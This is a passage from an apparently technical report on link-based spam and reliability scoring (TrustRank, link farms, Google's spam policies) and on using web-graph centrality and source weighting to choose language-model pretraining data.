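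In the five-page web, S has a PageRank of 0.23, of which jumps to S itself contribute 0.09. If S is the only vetted page, the other 61% seems to come from untrusted pages, which makes S look like spam. The problem is that A and B are also good, but nobody has vetted them. The usual correction is to estimate how much of the web is good, here three pages out of five, and to let the vetted pages stand in for all of it. Tripling the contribution from S gives these estimates:

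- X and Y have a spam mass of 100%.
- A and B both have 11%, although B has nearly twice A's PageRank.
- S has −17%, because a seed that stands in for other pages gets more credit than its own links justify.

The correction depends on a guess about the whole web, but the result doesn't penalize A for being less prominent than B.

Topical TrustRank corrects for the seeds' choice of subjects. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, pointed out that the scores from a whole seed set are a weighted average of the scores from its parts:

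t = Σ_i (m_i/m) · t_i

In this formula, m is the number of seeds, m_i is the number on topic i, and t_i is the list of scores that those seeds alone would produce. Suppose there are 90 seeds about sports and 10 about image processing. The surfer makes 90% of the jumps to sports pages, so if a spammer fools one sports site into linking to a spam page, that page may outrank a good page about image processing. Popular subjects also attract more spammers. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate t_i for each topic and add the lists without the weights. Each topic then gets the same total trust, so here each image-processing seed counts nine times as much as each sports seed.

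They tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites and took 20,005 seeds from a directory with 20 topics. A Swiss search engine had labeled 3,589 sites as spam.

| Method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with refinements | 33 |

The refinements included 326 narrower topics and dropping the half of each topic's seeds with the lowest trust scores. Wu and colleagues also split the seeds ten times into random groups of the same sizes as the topics. These splits left between 46 and 74 spam sites in the top ten buckets, so grouping by topic did help. But over all the labeled spam, the basic topical method moved sites down by only 2% more bucket positions than TrustRank. As with TrustRank, nearly all the benefit was at the top of the ranking.

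Wu and colleagues acknowledge that treating topics equally causes spam in small communities to rise. A large seed set is also hard to vet, and the Swiss seeds included 95 of the labeled spam sites. Even a large set doesn't guarantee good coverage. When the team used 194,000 directory pages as seeds on a separate crawl of 65 million pages, about 80% of the web graph still received no trust.

### From spam to truth

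All these methods rely on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People who make useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam, though spammers can trick them into it. But spammers often link to good pages to make their own look respectable, so TrustRank gives a page no credit for the links it makes, and Anti-TrustRank doesn't penalize a page for the links it receives.

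The assumption only has to fail occasionally to cause errors. In a seven-page example from the TrustRank paper, a spam page with one link from a good page gets a trust score of 0.13, slightly higher than one of the good pages. Another good page gets zero because nothing links to it.

A bigger problem for weighting a corpus by reliability is that the TrustRank evaluation counted a site as good if it wasn't trying to deceive search engines. Thirteen of the good sites had no useful content and were prominent only because banner ads linked to them automatically. A newspaper that printed falsehoods without manipulating its rankings would also have counted as good. There is also less reason to expect good sites to avoid linking to false claims than to spam. Hardly anyone sincerely recommends spam, but people who believe that vaccines cause autism willingly link to others who say so, and some of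 them run popular and otherwise respectable sites.

Links also have many purposes besides endorsement. A fact-checker links to the false story it debunks, and a web host's software adds "Site hosted by" links automatically. Even a sincere recommendation may only mean that a page is funny, convenient or well written. Dong and colleagues found gossip sites that ranked near the top for PageRank, which is based on links, but in the bottom half for accuracy.

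Still, spam and falsehood overlap. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites strong evidence that some kinds of manipulative search optimization are particularly common on known misinformation sites, so a method that catches link manipulation should also catch some of these sites.

In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how well links predict reliability. They built a graph of 17,057 English-language news sources and 909,354 links from 103 million articles. In one of their best methods, sources rated reliable start with +1 and those rated unreliable with −1, and both values spread forward along links as in TrustRank. An unreliable site therefore lowers the scores of the sites it links to, which does not happen in TrustRank.

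The team compared the results with NewsGuard's scores for 85 sites using rank correlation. The paper's headline figure is 0.80, but the seeds in that test included the sites being tested, so the algorithm already had their labels. With those labels withheld, the correlation was 0.67. PageRank, which uses no labels, reached 0.54. The seeds therefore seem to add information beyond popularity, though with so few sites some of the gap could be chance.

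Spreading reliability backwards, so that a source inherits the reputation of the sites it links to, gave only 0.30, probably because both good and bad outlets link to the BBC. This suggests that a news site's outgoing links are a poor guide to its reliability. It doesn't refute Anti-TrustRank, which works in the same direction but spreads only distrust.

The forward method correctly sorted 82% of 2,117 sources into reliable and unreliable, with "mixed" sources counted as unreliable. Calling every source reliable would have been right 77% of the time. The method worked best when trust lost more than half its strength at each link, whereas in TrustRank it loses 15%, so most of the useful information came from a source's close neighbors.

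Burdisso and colleagues had collected labels for 5,332 sources, but the graph included only 12% of the unreliable ones, compared with about two-thirds of the reliable ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about the obscure sites that a developer would most want help with.

Predictions based on links can also be badly wrong about individual sites. The links-only predictor that Kondrup and colleagues trained was nearly as accurate on average as their text-only one, but its worst error was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for text. They suggest that sites with few links may be responsible. Their links-only classifier went out of date within a month, perhaps partly because the links changed. Only 19% of the links in their three monthly graphs were present in every month, although some of this turnover may come from differences in what the crawler fetched.

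The choice of seeds can also build in a political preference. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) describes studies in which American and British news sites clustered by political bias, as did partisan sites in central Europe. If most of the seeds come from one cluster, most of the trust will probably stay there, whether or not its sites are more accurate than the others.

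## How spammers gamed link scores and how search engines responded

A high position in search results brings visitors and therefore money, so people have always faked whatever search engines treated as a sign of a good page. The oldest trick is keyword stuffing, or filling a page with the words people search for. It is easy because authors control every word on their own pages. PageRank was harder to fake because it depends mostly on links from other pages, so spammers started creating those pages too.

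### What a link farm yields

A link farm is a group of pages built to raise a target page's link-based score. Under PageRank, even a page that nobody links to gets a small score from the surfer's random jumps, and it can pass most of that score to the target. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* points out that extra pages cost almost nothing. The main expense is a domain name and a server address, but a spammer can spread that cost over many pages or avoid it by using free blog hosts.

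Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design for a link farm with one target page. Every farm page links only to the target, which links back only to the farm pages. All links the spammer gets from pages outside the farm go to the target.

Let p be the target's PageRank, k the number of farm pages, N the number of pages on the web, and L the score the target receives from outside links. As before, c is the surfer's chance of following a link, usually 0.85.

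1. The target passes cp to its farm pages, and random jumps add (1 − c)/N to each of them. Together they have cp + k(1 − c)/N.
2. The farm pages pass c times that total back to the target, which also has L and its own share of the jumps.

This gives

p = L + c[cp + k(1 − c)/N] + (1 − c)/N

and solving for p gives

p = L/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c at 0.85, the target's score is about 3.6L + (0.46k + 0.54)/N.

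The second term is the score the farm produces on its own. An average page has a score of 1/N, so a farm of 1,000 pages with no outside links gives its target the score of 460 average pages. The first term is the score from outside links, multiplied by 3.6. This factor doesn't depend on the farm's size, because a single farm page can return the target's score to it. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) likewise puts the usual gain from a two-page loop at three to four times. The spam pages X and Y in the five-page web are the smallest possible farm. With k = 1 and L = 0, the formula gives 1/N, or 0.20, which matches the PageRank score of each page.

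The formula also implies that an outside link is worth LN/(c(1 − c)) farm pages, or about 7.8LN. Suppose a page with 1,000 times the average PageRank has 50 links, one of which leads to the target. Then L is 0.85 × 1,000/50 = 17 times the average score, and the link is worth about 133 farm pages. A spammer who can create pages for free may not bother to get such a link.

Spammers can gain more by cooperating. If two of them have 1,000 farm pages each, and their targets link only to each other instead of to the farm pages, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average. The total score of all the pages stays the same, but the targets get more of it because the farm pages, which used to keep part of the score the targets passed to them, now get only the minimum from random jumps.

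Larger alliances don't always benefit every farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 pages. When the ten targets link to one another in a ring, the target of the largest farm scores lower than it would alone, so its owner might leave or charge the others for staying. When every target links to every other target, all ten gain, and the smallest farm gains the most.

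The most efficient farms are also the easiest to detect. Software often builds them, so suspiciously many pages have exactly the same number of links. Targets that link to one another also get far more PageRank than the pages outside their group contribute. Spam mass, which measures how much of a page's PageRank comes from untrusted pages, flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites in the AltaVista crawl, and around 95% of those were targets of very large farms. But more sophisticated spammers accept a slightly lower score and use irregular designs, which a search for identical link counts often misses. Looking for groups of pages that boost one another also catches bloggers who frequently link to their friends.

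### What a seed set leaves open

Because TrustRank's jumps go only to the seeds, farm pages have nothing of their own to pass on, and the second term of the formula disappears. A thousand farm pages are then worth no more than one. The first term remains, with L now measured in trust:

t = L/(1 − c²)

The spammer therefore needs a link from a page that has some trust. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use the term "hijacked links" for links from pages outside the farm, and mention web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards as places to get them.

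In the five-page web, B so far links only to the seed S. Suppose the owner of X tricks B's owner into adding a link to X.

| Page | TrustRank before | TrustRank after |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| A | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| X | 0 | 0.27 |
| Y | 0 | 0.23 |

B now has two links, so it passes X half of 0.85 × 0.177, which is 0.075. If X had no links of its own, it would stay at 0.075, below every good page. But X and Y pass the trust back and forth, which multiplies it by 3.6. X ends up with 0.27 of the total trust, more than the seed. The good pages lose half their trust, because a surfer who follows the new link can't get back to them until the next jump.

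The effect is this large because B has only two links. If B had a hundred links and the same trust, it would pass X a fiftieth as much. But on the real web, a spammer can collect hijacked links from many pages, and a link farm multiplies the trust from all of them.

### Fake pages and the limits of any score

Link farms are one case of a wider problem, in which a person creates many fake identities, or sybils, to improve the reputation of one. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist this. Symmetric, as Jonathan Traupman explains, means that relabeling the nodes leaves the reputations unchanged, so the score depends only on the pattern of links. PageRank is symmetric. (A function that gives every page the same score is symmetric and safe from fakes, but also useless, so the theorem applies only to nontrivial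 functions.)

No formula based only on the pattern of links can be completely safe from manipulation, as an extreme attack shows. Suppose page P ranks below page Q. The owner of P builds a fake copy of the entire web, page for page and link for link, with no links between the copy and the original. The fake Q has the same position in the copy as the real Q has in the original, so a symmetric function, which depends only on the pattern of links, must give them the same score. The owner of P now controls a page that ties with Q. Copying the entire web is impractical, but real link farms get much of the benefit with far fewer pages.

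Anchoring a score on a trusted page breaks the symmetry. The fake web contains copies of the seeds, but the copies aren't on the seed list, so they receive no jumps. Anchoring makes resistance possible but doesn't guarantee it. TrustRank uses anchors, and X's score still rises by a factor of 3.6 when it has one fake partner.

Some anchored scores do resist fake pages. One approach treats links as pipes with limited capacity and scores a page by how much could flow to it from a trusted page. Any flow to a spammer's pages must pass through links from honest pages, and adding fake pages behind those links doesn't increase the links' capacity.

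Hopcroft and Sheldon instead score a page by the probability that the surfer reaches it before the next jump. Only the first visit counts, so a loop that keeps bringing the surfer back adds nothing. They prove that a page can't raise its own score by changing its own links. Changing them can lower other pages' scores a little, but never enough to overtake a page that is at least twice as reputable. If jumps could land anywhere, a spammer with enough fake pages would receive many of them. Hopcroft and Sheldon point out that sending all jumps to a fixed set of trusted pages prevents this.

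When all the jumps go to S in the five-page web with the hijacked link, this method gives S a score of 1.00, B 0.79, A 0.52, X 0.50 and Y 0.43. X drops from first place to fourth. It still scores almost as high as A because the link from B is real, and the pattern of links doesn't show that B's owner was tricked into adding it.

### Getting links from good pages

Blog comments were an easy source of hijacked links because anyone could post a comment containing a link, and a script could post them in bulk. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced support for nofollow, an attribute that blog software can add to a link's HTML. Google gives no credit for a link with this attribute and doesn't penalize the blog where the comment appeared for it. eWeek reported that the three largest search engines backed the attribute. In the same article, Anil Dash of the blogging company Six Apart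 described "an economy around link spam" that would last until someone dealt with its underlying economics.

L falls to zero for links that carry the attribute, but spammers kept posting comments. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) noted that Google had just turned off comments on one of its own blogs, and that nofollow hadn't made them useful even there. Spammers probably persisted because posting by script takes so little effort that they gain little by checking which links count.

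Nofollow can't do much about bought links, because a site owner selling a link doesn't want to mark it as worthless. Bought links also undermine TrustRank's assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The owner of the good page sells the link knowingly, and it looks just like a sincere recommendation.

Google's browser toolbar displayed PageRank scores, which sellers could advertise. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Manually Nailing Site's PageRank* (2006) relayed forum posts about eBay sellers whose scores had dropped, though the posters could only guess why. A site owner could easily fake the displayed score by redirecting a page to a prominent address such as google.com, so some buyers may have paid for a score the seller didn't have.

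Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) announced a much broader response, later known as Penguin. It lowered the rankings of sites that Google believed were breaking its guidelines, including by keyword stuffing and link schemes. One example was a page with text that software had scrambled beyond recognition and links unrelated to that text. Google expected that a regular user might notice the change in 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones. The effect was larger in languages with more spam. Google didn't reveal which signals it used because spammers could have used that information to evade them.

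At first, Penguin used a list of sites that Google refreshed only periodically, so a site that had cleaned up its links might have to wait for the next refresh to recover. Illyes (2016), in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm*, announced that the data would update continuously, with changes usually taking effect soon after Google crawled a page again. Penguin also began to devalue spam instead of lowering the ranking of a whole site. Devaluing is safer when it isn't clear who is responsible for a link, because a company could use a penalty against a competitor by buying spam links to the competitor's site. It gains nothing by buying links that Google ignores.

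### Taking over a reputation

A spammer who buys an expired domain gets its existing links without having to persuade anyone to add one. The people who made those links rarely go back to check them, so the links stay up and give the new owner the same L as the old one. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) gives the example of a medical site's former domain that now hosts low-quality casino content. The post banned expired domain abuse, which it defined as buying a lapsed domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings with content of little value. Site owners could still use an old domain for a new site meant for people.

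The same announcement included a rule against what Google calls site reputation abuse and the search industry calls parasite SEO. An outside company places its pages on an active, established site, often for a fee, and the pages rank higher than they would on a site of their own. The rule took effect in May 2024 and originally covered only pages that the host published with little or no oversight.

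Google soon dropped that condition. It reviewed cases in which the host had some involvement, through licensing deals, part-ownership or white-label services, where one company produces pages that appear under another's brand. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the nature of the practice. From November, a page could break the rule even if the host supervised it closely.

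The post also said that moving the pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site didn't fix a violation, and that moving them to another established site might create the same problem there. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation was usually fine, provided that the old site didn't redirect to it and added nofollow to any links to it.

Human reviewers did most of the enforcement, by applying what Google calls manual actions. Enforcement reached Europe in January 2025. In Germany, a search for discount codes for the clothing retailer Zalando had previously returned many news sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that such third-party pages had disappeared from the top results.

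Publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews were an ordinary source of income. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, the European Commission opened a case in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The EU had found through its monitoring that Google was demoting news sites that included content from commercial partners, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

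Google partly gave way in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since August 30, 2026, manual actions under the policy have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area. They still apply elsewhere, so a page may appear in search results in Berlin but not in Boston (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). For European users, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that it eventually ranks independently.

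This milder remedy removes the unearned advantage without deciding whether anyone did anything wrong. The rule depends on motive, since the same coupon page can be a service to readers or an attempt to exploit the newspaper's ranking. Google says it doesn't just take a site's word for how it produced its content, which is possible when reviewers look at individual cases. A filter that processes billions of documents for a pretraining corpus can't practically establish motive, but it could score a section separately.

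### Lessons for training data

Spammers who use expired domains or pages hosted on other sites exploit scores attached to a domain name, and most source weights are attached the same way. A newspaper's weight would also apply to its coupon pages and to any casino pages a later owner put on the domain. Datasets published as lists of web addresses to download have a similar problem when domains lapse.

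Some defenses against link spam work poorly for pretraining data because they protect only the link score. Nofollow removes the ranking benefit of a link in a spam blog comment but leaves the comment on the page. If the text extractor keeps the comment, the model trains on the spammer's words at the blog's weight.

The results on fake identities also need care when applied to a corpus, because they concern the score of a single page. That score matters most in search, where the spammer wants one page at the top, but in a corpus the influence of all the spammer's pages adds up. With a flow-based score, 10,000 fake pages behind one good link can each score as high as a single page would. A developer who weighted pages by that score would give the spammer 10,000 times as much total weight as one page would get.

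TrustRank does better on this point. A farm that doesn't link to outside pages holds L/(1 − c) in total, or about 6.7L, whether it has two pages or 10,000. X and Y, for example, hold 0.50 between them. But this limits the farm's total weight only if weights are proportional to trust. If the developer keeps every page above a threshold score and weights them equally, the spammer can divide the trust among as many pages as will pass. A single weight per domain is worse still, because each new page on a trusted domain gets the full weight.

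Bad sources are harder to correct for in pretraining than in search. Google can demote a page within days and restore it if the demotion was a mistake. A developer can remove a bad source from the next corpus, but the existing model keeps what it learned from that source unless further training changes it. Old crawls can also still contain spam pages that their owners deleted years ago.

Developers also get much less feedback than search engines do. Searchers see which page they were sent to, and their clicks and complaints give the search engine information about that page. A language model's answer usually comes from patterns learned across many documents, so a false statement is hard to trace to a particular source. The direct way to find out what one source contributed is to train a second model without it, which is far too expensive to do for thousands of sources. Publishers also help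 correct a search engine's mistakes, because they notice when their traffic falls, and some have complained to the European Commission. A publisher whose weight in a training corpus drops to zero sees no change in its traffic and may never find out.

The European compromise would also be hard to copy in pretraining. A search engine can apply one rule in Berlin and another in Boston because it ranks pages anew for each search. The weights in a corpus affect a single set of model parameters, which users everywhere share unless the developer trains separate models.

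The rewards also differ. A spammer who reaches the top of the results gets visitors almost immediately, while someone who plants text for a future model waits months for an effect that may never come. That should discourage people who only want quick sales, though not necessarily a government or company with a long-term interest in models' answers. But ordinary search spam can end up in a corpus even if the spammers never think about language models. Spammers build link farms to inflate the kind of prominence that Common Crawl uses to choose what to fetch. A site that Google has demoted stays online, and its HTML contains no record of the demotion, so a crawler can download it like any other site.

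## Choosing training pages by their position in the web graph

Common Crawl already uses links to decide what to fetch, and several teams have tested whether developers should also use link position to choose training text from what the crawler collects. Prominence in the web graph has turned out to be a poor way to select text on its own. Common Crawl publishes two measures of it, PageRank and harmonic centrality, for free with each monthly web graph, which covers between 94 and 163 million domains (Burns, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, 2026).

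### Harmonic, betweenness and Katz centrality

Unlike PageRank, which follows a random surfer, harmonic centrality is based on distance. It is higher the fewer links it takes to reach a page from other pages:

H(x) = Σ_y 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from page y to page x. A page one link away adds 1, a page two links away adds 1/2, and a page with no path to x adds nothing. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, designed the measure to replace closeness, which divides 1 by the sum of all the distances. On the web, some pages can't reach x at all, so that sum is infinite and closeness is zero. Of the measures they compared, only harmonic centrality met all three of their requirements, one of which is that a new link to a page always raises its score. (That also suits the owner of a link farm.)

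Betweenness centrality measures how often a page lies on the shortest route between two others:

B(x) = Σ_{y,z} σ_yz(x)/σ_yz

σ_yz is the number of shortest paths from y to z, and σ_yz(x) is the number of those that pass through x.

Katz centrality counts all the paths that lead to a page, with less weight for longer ones:

K(x) = Σ_t β^t · n_t(x)

n_t(x) is the number of paths of t links that end at x, and β is a discount small enough to keep the sum finite. Each page starts with 1 point, for the path of length zero. Katz centrality is closely related to PageRank, but a page doesn't divide its score among its links, so a link from a page with three hundred links is worth as much as one from an equally central page with three.

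In the five-page web, S links to A and B, A links to B, B links to S, and the spam pages X and Y link to each other. With β at 0.5, the scores are:

| Page | PageRank | Harmonic | Betweenness | Katz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.23 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| A | 0.13 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.24 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| X | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The spam pages no longer score higher than A, but only because there are so few of them. A hundred new pages linking to X would add 100 to its harmonic centrality.

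### Early tests of PageRank and link counts

Li and colleagues thought that text from more central hosts might be better for training. They sorted their filtered English web text into five bins by each host's PageRank in Common Crawl's graph, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens from each bin. None of the bins beat a random sample from all five, which scored 27.8 on their core benchmark, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The bins scored between 26.1 and 27.3, and the top fifth by PageRank did worst. Using a quality classifier to select from the same kind of text gave a score of 30.2.

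The random sample contained nothing the bins lacked, so its advantage probably came from variety. But the differences are small. Two runs on unfiltered text in the same paper scored 27.5 and 27.8, and Li and colleagues say they couldn't explore this kind of variation sufficiently.

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, tested link counts at the crawling stage instead. They simulated a crawler on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. It started from 10,000 random pages and queued the pages they linked to. In each round it took the 10,000 pages at the front of the queue and added the pages they linked to, until it had taken 20 million pages. One version ordered the queue by number of incoming links, which closely tracks PageRank. Another used random order, and a third used the scores from Li and colleagues' classifier.

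The team then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each collection. They compared these models with one trained on the pages that the same classifier ranked in the top tenth of the whole index, and they treated that model's score as the best achievable.

| Crawling order | 20 million pages | Best 20 million of 40 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
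| Highest classifier score | 95.3% | not tested |

Choosing pages by their number of incoming links worked worse than having no preference, even though the simulation gave that crawler an unrealistic advantage. It could use the full number of links to every page, while a real crawler can count only the links it has found so far.

"Best achievable" here means best according to one classifier, which also guided the winning crawler. The final scores came from separate benchmark tasks, so the comparison isn't circular. But the "best achievable" selection wasn't a true limit, because the classifier-guided crawl beat it on world knowledge and language understanding, though it fell well short on reading comprehension. The classifier-guided crawl also saved less effort than the table suggests, because the crawler had to download each page to score it. It visited about 46 million pages to select its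 20 million. The team extrapolated that the link-count crawler would have needed 96 million to do as well.

Pages with high classifier scores tended to link to other high-scoring pages, and the pattern held two links away. A crawler can therefore use the pages that link to a page as some evidence of its quality, but a count of incoming links gives links from good and bad pages equal weight.

### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

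Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, made a more optimistic case for using link position. They suspected that a model learns broadly reusable patterns from central hosts and specialized knowledge from peripheral ones, so a mixture would work better than either alone. They call the method WebGraphMix.

They calculated betweenness and Katz centrality for 13.9 million hosts with 439.6 million links between them, which took less than nine hours of GPU time in total. They gave each document its host's score. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from the most central hosts, the least central hosts, or a mixture, and averaged each model's accuracy over 23 tasks.

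| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.8 |
| PageRank (approximate) | 39.6 |
| Half central, half peripheral, by betweenness | 41.4 |
| Quality classifier | 42.3 |
| Mixture and classifier combined | 43.8 |

The team computed the PageRank row with eigenvector centrality, which takes less compute than PageRank and usually ranks pages in a similar order. They also tested WebOrganizer, a method that chooses a mixture of topics and formats. It scored 42.1, but its developers had to train 512 small models to find the mixture.

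Text from peripheral hosts helped more on knowledge tasks than text from central ones. Text from the hosts with the lowest betweenness raised the average on these tasks by 1.2 points over random selection, while text from the hosts with the highest betweenness lowered it by 0.3. Nearly half of that gain came from a set of logic puzzles from a law school admission test, which the benchmark counts as a knowledge task. The result for Katz centrality is more convincing, because text from the hosts with the lowest scores raised the average by 1.1 points and improved results on all five of the other knowledge tasks, including trivia and science questions.

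Badoni and colleagues also conclude that central hosts are better for symbolic reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker, since choosing the most central hosts by Katz centrality improved reasoning by 1.4 points and choosing the least central improved it by 1.2. The most central hosts also lowered reading comprehension by 2.4 points, the largest change in either direction.

Five of the six mixtures tested at this size beat random selection, so mixing probably helps a little. But more than half of the winning mixture's gain came from three tasks: everyday multiple-choice questions, the law school puzzles and closing brackets in the right order. On trivia questions in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the mixture lowered accuracy from 15.3% to 13.0%, while the quality classifier raised it to 26.8%.

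The team also trained models with 412 million parameters. At that size, the best mixture beat random selection by only 0.1 points, and the half-and-half mixture that did best at the larger size scored a point below random selection. Badoni and colleagues think the benefit grows with model size, but with only two sizes tested, it's hard to tell whether the difference is due to size or chance.

The top score of 43.8 may have even less to do with links. To combine centrality with the classifier's score, the team rescaled each score s to e^(s − m), where m is the highest score on that measure. Facebook has the highest betweenness, 0.198, and most hosts have less than 0.00001. If the team applied the formula to the raw scores, as the paper describes, Facebook gets 1, a few other very large sites get somewhat less, and nearly every other host gets 0.82, whether it is a regional hub or almost isolated.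 The classifier would therefore have determined almost the entire ranking.

In that case, part of the advantage over the classifier alone could be luck. Almost two-thirds of the advantage came from two tasks, a five-way multiple-choice test and a set of yes-or-no questions, on which the classifier-only model did barely better than guessing.

### Choosing hosts for a crawler

A developer who already has the text can run a classifier on it, but a crawler has to choose hosts before reading them, so centrality might be more useful for crawling. Ostendorff investigated this for the Common Crawl Foundation. Roughly half of the variation in classifier scores is between hosts, so a crawler could collect much higher-scoring text by choosing the right ones.

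A simulated crawler could take only 10% of the pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and it worked through the hosts in a fixed order. Ordering hosts by centrality found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as random order. Ordering them with perfect knowledge of each host would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also reduced the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) in the collection from 422 to 223.

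Language explains part of the weak link between centrality and classifier scores. Li and colleagues' classifier, trained on English text, gives the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language. Within each group, more central hosts have slightly higher scores, with a correlation of +0.06 among English hosts and +0.02 among non-English hosts. When Ostendorff pooled the two groups, the correlation became −0.08.

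This can't be the main reason for the earlier failures, because Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both used English pages. Even among English hosts, the strongest correlation for any classifier was only 0.24. Ostendorff cautions that a positive correlation within one language doesn't prove that centrality would help a crawler with a limited budget.

Reading a few pages from each host worked much better. The simulated crawler fetched three pages per host, scored them, and then fetched the rest of the pages from the hosts whose samples scored best. With a small budget, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. As the budget grew, the ratio fell to 1.7. Crawling central hosts more deeply made almost no difference.

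Common Crawl's choice of pages to fetch didn't follow quality either. Across 5.7 million hosts, the share of a host's known pages that it had fetched correlated at −0.08 with the share of good pages among those fetched. Ostendorff estimates that a single crawl left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched, assuming that a host's unfetched pages are like its fetched ones. Among the neglected hosts that could be sorted by type, the most common were news sites and scholarly repositories, which a developer interested in reliability would probably want.

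Ostendorff judged pages only by their classifier scores, and did not train models on them or run a live crawl. In a live crawl, a central host with poor text might still lead the crawler to good pages elsewhere.

### Why prominence is a poor guide

Many links aren't endorsements. The ten hosts with the highest betweenness in the graph that Badoni and colleagues used include Facebook, Google, YouTube and Instagram, which many sites link to so that visitors can follow or share something. English Wikipedia ranks tenth, below articlement.com, where the sample text advertises a shuttle service from Denver to Vail, and gmpg.org, a small technical site that many blog templates link to automatically.

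The largest hubs have the same problem as blog platforms because one score covers many unrelated authors. Ostendorff found that highly central hosts have both good and bad pages. Pages on a small site about one subject are more likely to resemble one another, but such a site seldom has many links.

Favoring central hosts also makes a corpus less varied. Badoni and colleagues warn that it could leave out small organizations, niche communities and languages with fewer links between their sites, because the hubs are mostly large platforms dominated by English.

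These arguments count against popularity, but less strongly against trust that starts from vetted sources. None of the four studies used a vetted seed set. Yu and colleagues started their crawls from a random sample of 10,000 pages, and the centrality measures treated every host as an equally good starting point. A developer could anchor Katz centrality the way TrustRank anchors PageRank, by giving the initial points only to vetted pages. Kondrup and colleagues did combine links with expert ratings, but to predict credibility rather than to choose training text.

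None of the studies reported a separate result for truthfulness either. The full set of 53 tasks from Li and colleagues includes 219 questions about telling common misconceptions from the truth, but for PageRank they reported only averages over many tasks. Training on the most prominent fifth of the web gave an average score of 12.9 on the full set, compared with 14.6 for unfiltered text, and one task can't account for much of that gap.

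A first test of vetted seeds would take fairly little compute. Badoni and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in about 90 hours on four GPUs. A university group could train one model on text weighted by trust propagated from fact-checked sources and another on a random sample, then compare how often each repeats common falsehoods.

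## Whether favouring reliable sources makes a model more truthful

The case for weighting by reliability rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Giving unreliable sources less weight reduces how often the model trains on a false statement.
2. The true version then makes up a larger share of what the model reads about that fact.
3. The model learns the version it sees more often.
4. When someone asks, the model gives that version.

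Researchers have tested parts of this chain, though mostly one part at a time and on small models.

### When weighting makes the truth more common

Suppose T passages in a corpus state a fact correctly and F passages repeat one false version. Weighting changes the odds of true to false text as follows:

new odds = (T/F) · (w_T/w_F)

Here w_T is the average weight of the correct passages and w_F is that of the false ones. For example, a corpus might contain 40 correct passages and 60 that repeat a myth. Reliable sources published 30 of the correct passages and 5 of the false ones, and the developer gives passages from those sources a weight of 4 and all others a weight of 1. The correct passages now count as 30 × 4 + 10 = 130 and the false ones as 5 × 4 + 55 = 75, so the correct passages' share of the total weight rises from 40% to 63%.

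If reliable sources had published half of each group, the share would have stayed at 40%. Weighting therefore helps only with falsehoods concentrated in low-rated sources. It does little about a myth that reliable newspapers and textbooks repeat as often as other sources do.

Some evidence suggests that falsehoods cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used news articles in which annotators had labeled each event as certainly true, certainly false or something in between. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the death in "Nobody died" would be labeled false even if the sentence is true. The result also concerns clustering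 within articles, so it doesn't show that false claims are more common on low-rated sites.

### What a model learns from contradictory text

A model trained on two versions of a fact may retain both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes tests on four models fine-tuned on conflicting facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two competing answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the probabilities were just as evenly split in the other three models. Across different wordings of the same question, GPT-2 XL produced both answers for 48% of the facts, and the others did so for more than 65%.

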